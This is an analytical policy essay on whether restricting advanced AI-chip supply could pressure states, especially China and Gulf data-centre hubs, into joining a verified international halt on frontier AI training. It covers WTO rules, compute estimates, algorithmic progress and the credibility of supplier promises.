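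Retaliating without WTO permission breaks the rules even if the original measure also broke them. China answered the American steel tariffs within weeks with its own duties on American goods. In 2023 a panel ruled that those duties were illegal as well, and China appealed to the WTO's appeals court, which has no judges. The United States has also acted alone, and in 2020 a panel upheld a Chinese complaint about extra American duties on some $250 billion of goods (Space War's *WTO faults US over Trump's China tariffs* (2020)). Brazil and the EU have each passed laws that let them retaliate when an opponent appeals to the empty court. It is doubtful that WTO rules permit this, but there is no working appeals court to stop them.

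The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) proposes that a panel only record that a government has claimed the security exception. This would fully protect the supply condition, but it would also protect China if Beijing cut off rare earths to halt members and called that a security measure. The change would need the votes of three-quarters of WTO members, and the EU has said that the idea behind it has no basis in the agreements.

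An earlier American proposal, from December 2024, suits a halt better. A country hurt by another's security measure could bring a "non-violation" complaint, which does not allege that any rule was broken. The measure would stay in place, and the two sides would negotiate compensation, such as lower tariffs on other goods. It is unclear whether the Trump administration still supports this proposal (IELP Blog, *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions*, 2026). Even if the proposal is not adopted, supplier states could offer such compensation to friendly non-members, though a generous offer would make it easier for those countries to stay out of the halt.

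China could do more damage by withholding rare earths than by winning a trade case. The United States, the EU and Japan challenged Chinese limits on rare-earth exports in 2012 and won, and China lifted its quotas in January 2015. The EU and Japan could bring a similar case through the interim arrangement, but the last one took nearly three years.

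## How much pressure the condition puts on states outside

A state that cannot buy chips has options besides a trade complaint. It could join the halt, which the supply condition is meant to encourage, or continue developing AI with the chips it has and any it can make, rent or smuggle. Its choice depends heavily on how many chips it already has and whether it believes the suppliers will keep to the condition.

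### What China could do with the chips it has

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's count, which gives Google about 5 million, or a quarter of the total. The five big American cloud companies owned about 14 million of the 20 million.

China had far fewer. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by then, within a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of about two million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* works from how much computing Chinese users need, then allows for idle chips. Its central assumption is that 20% of the country's chips are working at any moment, and a change of one percentage point moves the total by about 186,000 H100-equivalents. That implies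 a total of around 3.7 million. Across its full range of assumptions, the total would be about 7.4 million if 10% of chips are working and 2.5 million if 30% are.

Even the lowest of these totals is ample for training. On the slower assumption used earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations a second for each H100, the arithmetic for 100,000 of them is:

100,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

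China could therefore use 5% of a stock of two million chips to complete, in a month, a training run a hundred times the halt drafts' limit. Many of its chips are weaker models, and they belong to many different companies, so enough of them would have to be brought together in one network, which a determined government could order. Huawei's output would keep China's stock growing even if all foreign sales and smuggling stopped.

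### Whether chips can be stockpiled

Belfield's claim that AI chips are hard to stockpile is right for a country trying to win a race. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If it kept tripling every year while China's stock stayed the same, China's share would fall from 10% to about 1% in two years.

But the old chips would still work as fast as before, even if a glut lowered their price, and buyers still want them. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that renting an H100 costs more now than it did several years ago, although computing has usually become cheaper as better chips arrived. Meta is keeping some older data centres running longer than it planned. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Greg Allen reports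 Google's statement that even its eight-year-old AI chips are fully in use.

Chips also wear out slowly. Even if a tenth of them failed each year, far more than the 0.45% mentioned earlier, 59,000 of 100,000 H100s would still work after five years. Those could complete the 10^26 FLOP run in 49 days.

MIRI expects non-members' stocks to dwindle as chips break and become obsolete. Better algorithms work in the opposite direction. With the yearly improvement rates that Barnett cites, the time for a hundredfold cut in the computation that a capability needs is:

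years = log(100) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

The table shows when a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take only 10^24. It assumes that a state starts with 100,000 H100s, buys no more and loses a tenth of them each year.

| Yearly improvement | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | H100s still working | Time they would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 64,000 | 11 hours |
| 10 times | 2 | 81,000 | 9 hours |
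| 60 times | 1.1 | 89,000 | 8 hours |

At any of these rates, algorithms improve much faster than chips fail. By the end of each period, a cluster of 1,000 H100s could train the same model in 29 days.

These rates come from a world in which thousands of researchers share methods and run experiments on millions of chips. A halt would ban much of that work in member states, and a non-member working alone would improve its methods more slowly. MIRI thinks a rogue state short of chips would need many years to cancel out the members' advantage this way. That seems reasonable for Iran or North Korea, but it is not for China, which has two million H100-equivalents and some of the best AI laboratories.

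A stockpile would therefore be very useful to a state that meant to defy a halt. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stock up in advance, and a publicly negotiated supply condition would give them plenty of notice.

### States with few chips

Most countries have little AI computing power and no company that trains frontier models, so they would give up very little by joining a halt. They would still have to pay for inspections. MIRI concedes that monitoring costs would be large for small economies, and wants the United States, China and other rich members to do the early work.

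The threat of losing chips would not worry these states much. If non-members could still buy AI services and rent small clusters, the condition would hardly affect a hospital in a non-member state. The hospital could also download a model and run it on a few chips. Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable.

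Money and technical help look more promising than cutting off AI services and rentals altogether, though O'Keefe warns that China may offer poorer countries technology with fewer conditions. That competition would largely disappear if China were a member.

MIRI worries that companies in member states might move banned research to unmonitored places, and that a few leading researchers could take their knowledge with them. The condition would also make such moves harder in these countries, whether or not their governments joined, because a laboratory that moved to a country with almost no chips would lack the hardware to train models. Preventing these moves matters more to a halt than getting one more country to join.

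### Gulf and Asian buyers

The condition would put the most pressure on states that have invested heavily in becoming data-centre hubs, such as the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia. They have land, power and capital, but they cannot make advanced chips. A hub that stops receiving new chips falls behind its competitors within a year or two.

Denying chips to a hub that rents out computing power puts less pressure on it if it has already bought many. Under a halt, chips outside the regime would become scarce, and their owners could charge high rents to customers that members had to turn away. Belfield compares such a place to a tax haven and expects members to stop exporting to it, but that would not remove the chips it already has. The import bans that MIRI proposes would take away a hub's ordinary customers but would not deter a foreign government that wanted to rent chips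 for a secret training run.

Suppliers have the most influence before the big deliveries, because each shipment that carries no obligation to join reduces it. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment urged the Trump administration to use chips as leverage in deals with countries that lean towards neither Washington nor Beijing. It also warned that largely removing controls outside China would speed the transfer of a core technology to states that do not share American interests, including those in the Gulf. Washington has allowed G42 and Humain to buy 70,000 chips, a small part of what the Emirati and Saudi governments want, so suppliers still have most of their leverage.

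India would be harder to pressure. It is too large and too useful to Washington to be treated like a small buyer, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group has already exempted it from a rule that everyone else had to follow. Its government could reasonably expect to get chips without joining if it waited.

### China as founder or target

Chinese companies feel the shortage. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. Allen also quotes a Tencent executive who called limited computing resources the most severe problem.

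But China's government, not these companies, would decide whether to join a halt, and it has behaved as if it could wait. American officials approved H200 sales in December 2025, yet no H200s had reached China by April 2026. Feith suggests that Beijing may want its laboratories to rely on Huawei, may be holding out for better chips, or may already be getting them through smuggling and rental. The November rule has made renting harder, but it is too early to know whether that has changed the government's thinking.

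If denial speeds up Chinese chipmaking, as critics of export controls argue, the pressure will fall over time. Allen cites a 2024 review by Bernstein Research, which found that China's progress in each part of the chip industry depended mainly on how complex that part was. But the American ban on the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 convinced Chinese leaders that they had to become self-reliant. The memory maker YMTC began replacing American equipment in 2019, with more than 800 people working on it full time, before any significant controls applied to it. Allen concludes that controls increased China's desire for its own chips, which is different from speeding up its progress. YMTC acted on fear alone, so merely announcing a supply condition for a halt could start similar programmes in any country that could afford one.

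China would probably not join for the chips alone. Its best reason to join is that the United States would stop too. A halt would freeze frontier training by American companies that own about seven times as much computing power as all of China. A government that fears losing the AI race would value this far more than permission to buy Nvidia's products. The chips would be a second inducement, since they would let Chinese firms and hospitals use more AI while nobody trained larger models.

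The pressure on other states would also depend on whether China joined. MIRI argues that if the regime included China, the United States and their close allies, it would be virtually impossible for any outside country to make state-of-the-art AI chips. If China stayed out, other non-members might be able to buy chips there instead, although Huawei makes too few to supply many foreign buyers soon.

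### Deny, sell or offer

Three groups want to use the same control over chips for different ends. One wants to deny chips to China to keep an American lead. In September 2026, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Amodei expects such measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that this lead would also let American companies take longer to make their models safe without a Chinese company overtaking them.

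Feith worries more about what governments will do with AI. Feith argues that AI lets a state track and coerce individuals and pick out military targets one by one, so the United States should not help governments without constitutional limits acquire it.

Supporters of selling AI chips to China hope to make it depend on American technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued to President Trump that it was better for America if China relied on US-designed chips than if it had none, according to Phenomenal World (2025). Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, defended the H200 sales by saying that winning requires "the best innovation and the most diffusion" (Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*).

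AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* makes the good counterargument that a buyer can run Chinese models on American chips. Allen adds that if the United States offered China unlimited nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own shipyards. Beijing's reluctance to take H200s suggests that it understands the plan and does not intend to become dependent on American chips.

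**Those who want to offer chips for joining**, such as MIRI, Belfield and O'Keefe, need part of what each of the other groups wants: suppliers must first withhold chips, so that they have something to offer, and then sell them to states that join. People who deny chips in order to stay ahead would find the second step hard. Feith objects to China's government having the chips, and that government would be the same after it joined a halt. Its police and army could still use chips that only ran existing models. People who want to stay ahead would have to decide that a verified halt was worth accepting that, and Amodei, who wants to coordinate with China while keeping the controls, has not proposed doing so.

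### Two objections to bargaining with chips

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a lasting chokepoint. It says that smuggling is profitable and growing, and that developers now gain a great deal from better algorithms, as DeepSeek did. It adds that a country's benefit from AI depends increasingly on how widely it uses models, including small ones that run on ordinary hardware. The paper proposes adding other controls, such as limits on training computation and checks on who can use frontier models through the cloud.

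Chatham House was criticising attempts to slow China down, but its point about algorithms is even more damaging to a halt, as the table above shows. Its point about small models also matters, because a state that can get most of what it wants from them will not give up much for frontier chips. But the remedy it proposes is close to what a halt regime would do, since the drafts limit training directly and use chip supply to support that limit.

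Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues that the right chip policy depends on how near superintelligence is. If it is close and needs the best chips, a blockade of a few years could give the United States a permanent advantage. If it is far off, controls shut American firms out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese firms. In February 2026 Brookings judged that progress had levelled off, so it supported looser controls.

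That judgement was outdated before the year ended. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. By Brookings' reasoning, the controls should now be tighter.

When superintelligence looks near, governments that fear it have more reason to negotiate, but those that expect to control it have more reason to race. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins". A government that believes this will not halt AI development in exchange for chips to run hospital software. The pressure the condition puts on a major power therefore depends on what its leaders believe about the danger, and chip supply does little to change those beliefs.

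### Beijing's reply to Amodei

China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay two days after it appeared. According to the Associated Press, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance.

The state-backed newspaper *Global Times* was much harsher. In an editorial described in The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), it called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for protecting an American monopoly and shutting China out of AI governance. It also said that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI.

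People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Chinese experts. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, called it contradictory to say that slowing AI requires cooperation with China while trying to widen the lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Anthropic would gain if those models fell behind, but that does not settle whether Amodei is right about the danger.

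All of this was a response to a plan for denying chips, so it is poor evidence of how Beijing would answer an offer of chips in return for a verified halt. Nobody has made such an offer. Xiang's complaint would be much weaker under one, since China would get chips by cooperating. The complaint about exclusion would remain if Washington alone decided whether China had complied.

### Why a threat needs a credible offer

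"No chips unless you join" puts pressure on a state only if the state also believes that it will get chips if it does join. Let V be the value to it of the chips on offer, p the chance that suppliers deliver them if it joins, and q the chance that they really cut it off if it stays out. By joining, it raises its chance of getting chips from 1 − q to p, so:

value of the offer = V × (p + q − 1)

Suppose the chips are worth $10 billion to a government. If it thinks suppliers are 90% likely to keep their promise to supply members and 90% likely to carry out their threat to refuse non-members, joining raises the expected value of the chips it gets by $8 billion. At 60% each, the gain is $2 billion. At 50% each, it is zero, because the government is as likely to get chips by staying out as by joining.

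American policy since 2025 has lowered both numbers. Washington reversed its block on the H20 and then approved the more powerful H200. According to Feith, it also shelved its rule on the affiliates of restricted companies after Beijing threatened to retaliate. China gave up no AI development in return, so its leaders have reason to think that waiting and applying counter-pressure will work again, which lowers q.

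Other buyers can judge p from Washington's decision to drop the diffusion rule, and the larger allowances it offered, after four months. Chatham House calls American policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and advises allied and middle-sized powers not to depend on AI systems they do not control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes "mixed signals" in January 2026, when officials reopened H200 sales to China while Congress was considering limits on renting chips remotely.

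Companies also react to this uncertainty. CNAS reports that in March 2026 Nvidia moved TSMC production capacity from H200s to its next-generation Vera Rubin chips because sales to China had stalled and American customers had firm orders. A state that joined a halt could likewise be allowed to buy chips but find none available.

The AI OVERWATCH Act's ban on Blackwell-class sales to China would raise q. But unless the ban exempted states that join a halt, it would reduce p to zero for those chips for as long as it lasted.

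Suppliers could raise p by shipping the first chips to a sealed warehouse in a third country that both sides trusted, before the candidate state opened its data centres to inspectors. The warehouse's custodian would release the chips once inspectors had confirmed the state's register, and return them if the state backed out. Washington could not take back that shipment if it later changed its policy, but the state would still have to trust Washington for the next one.
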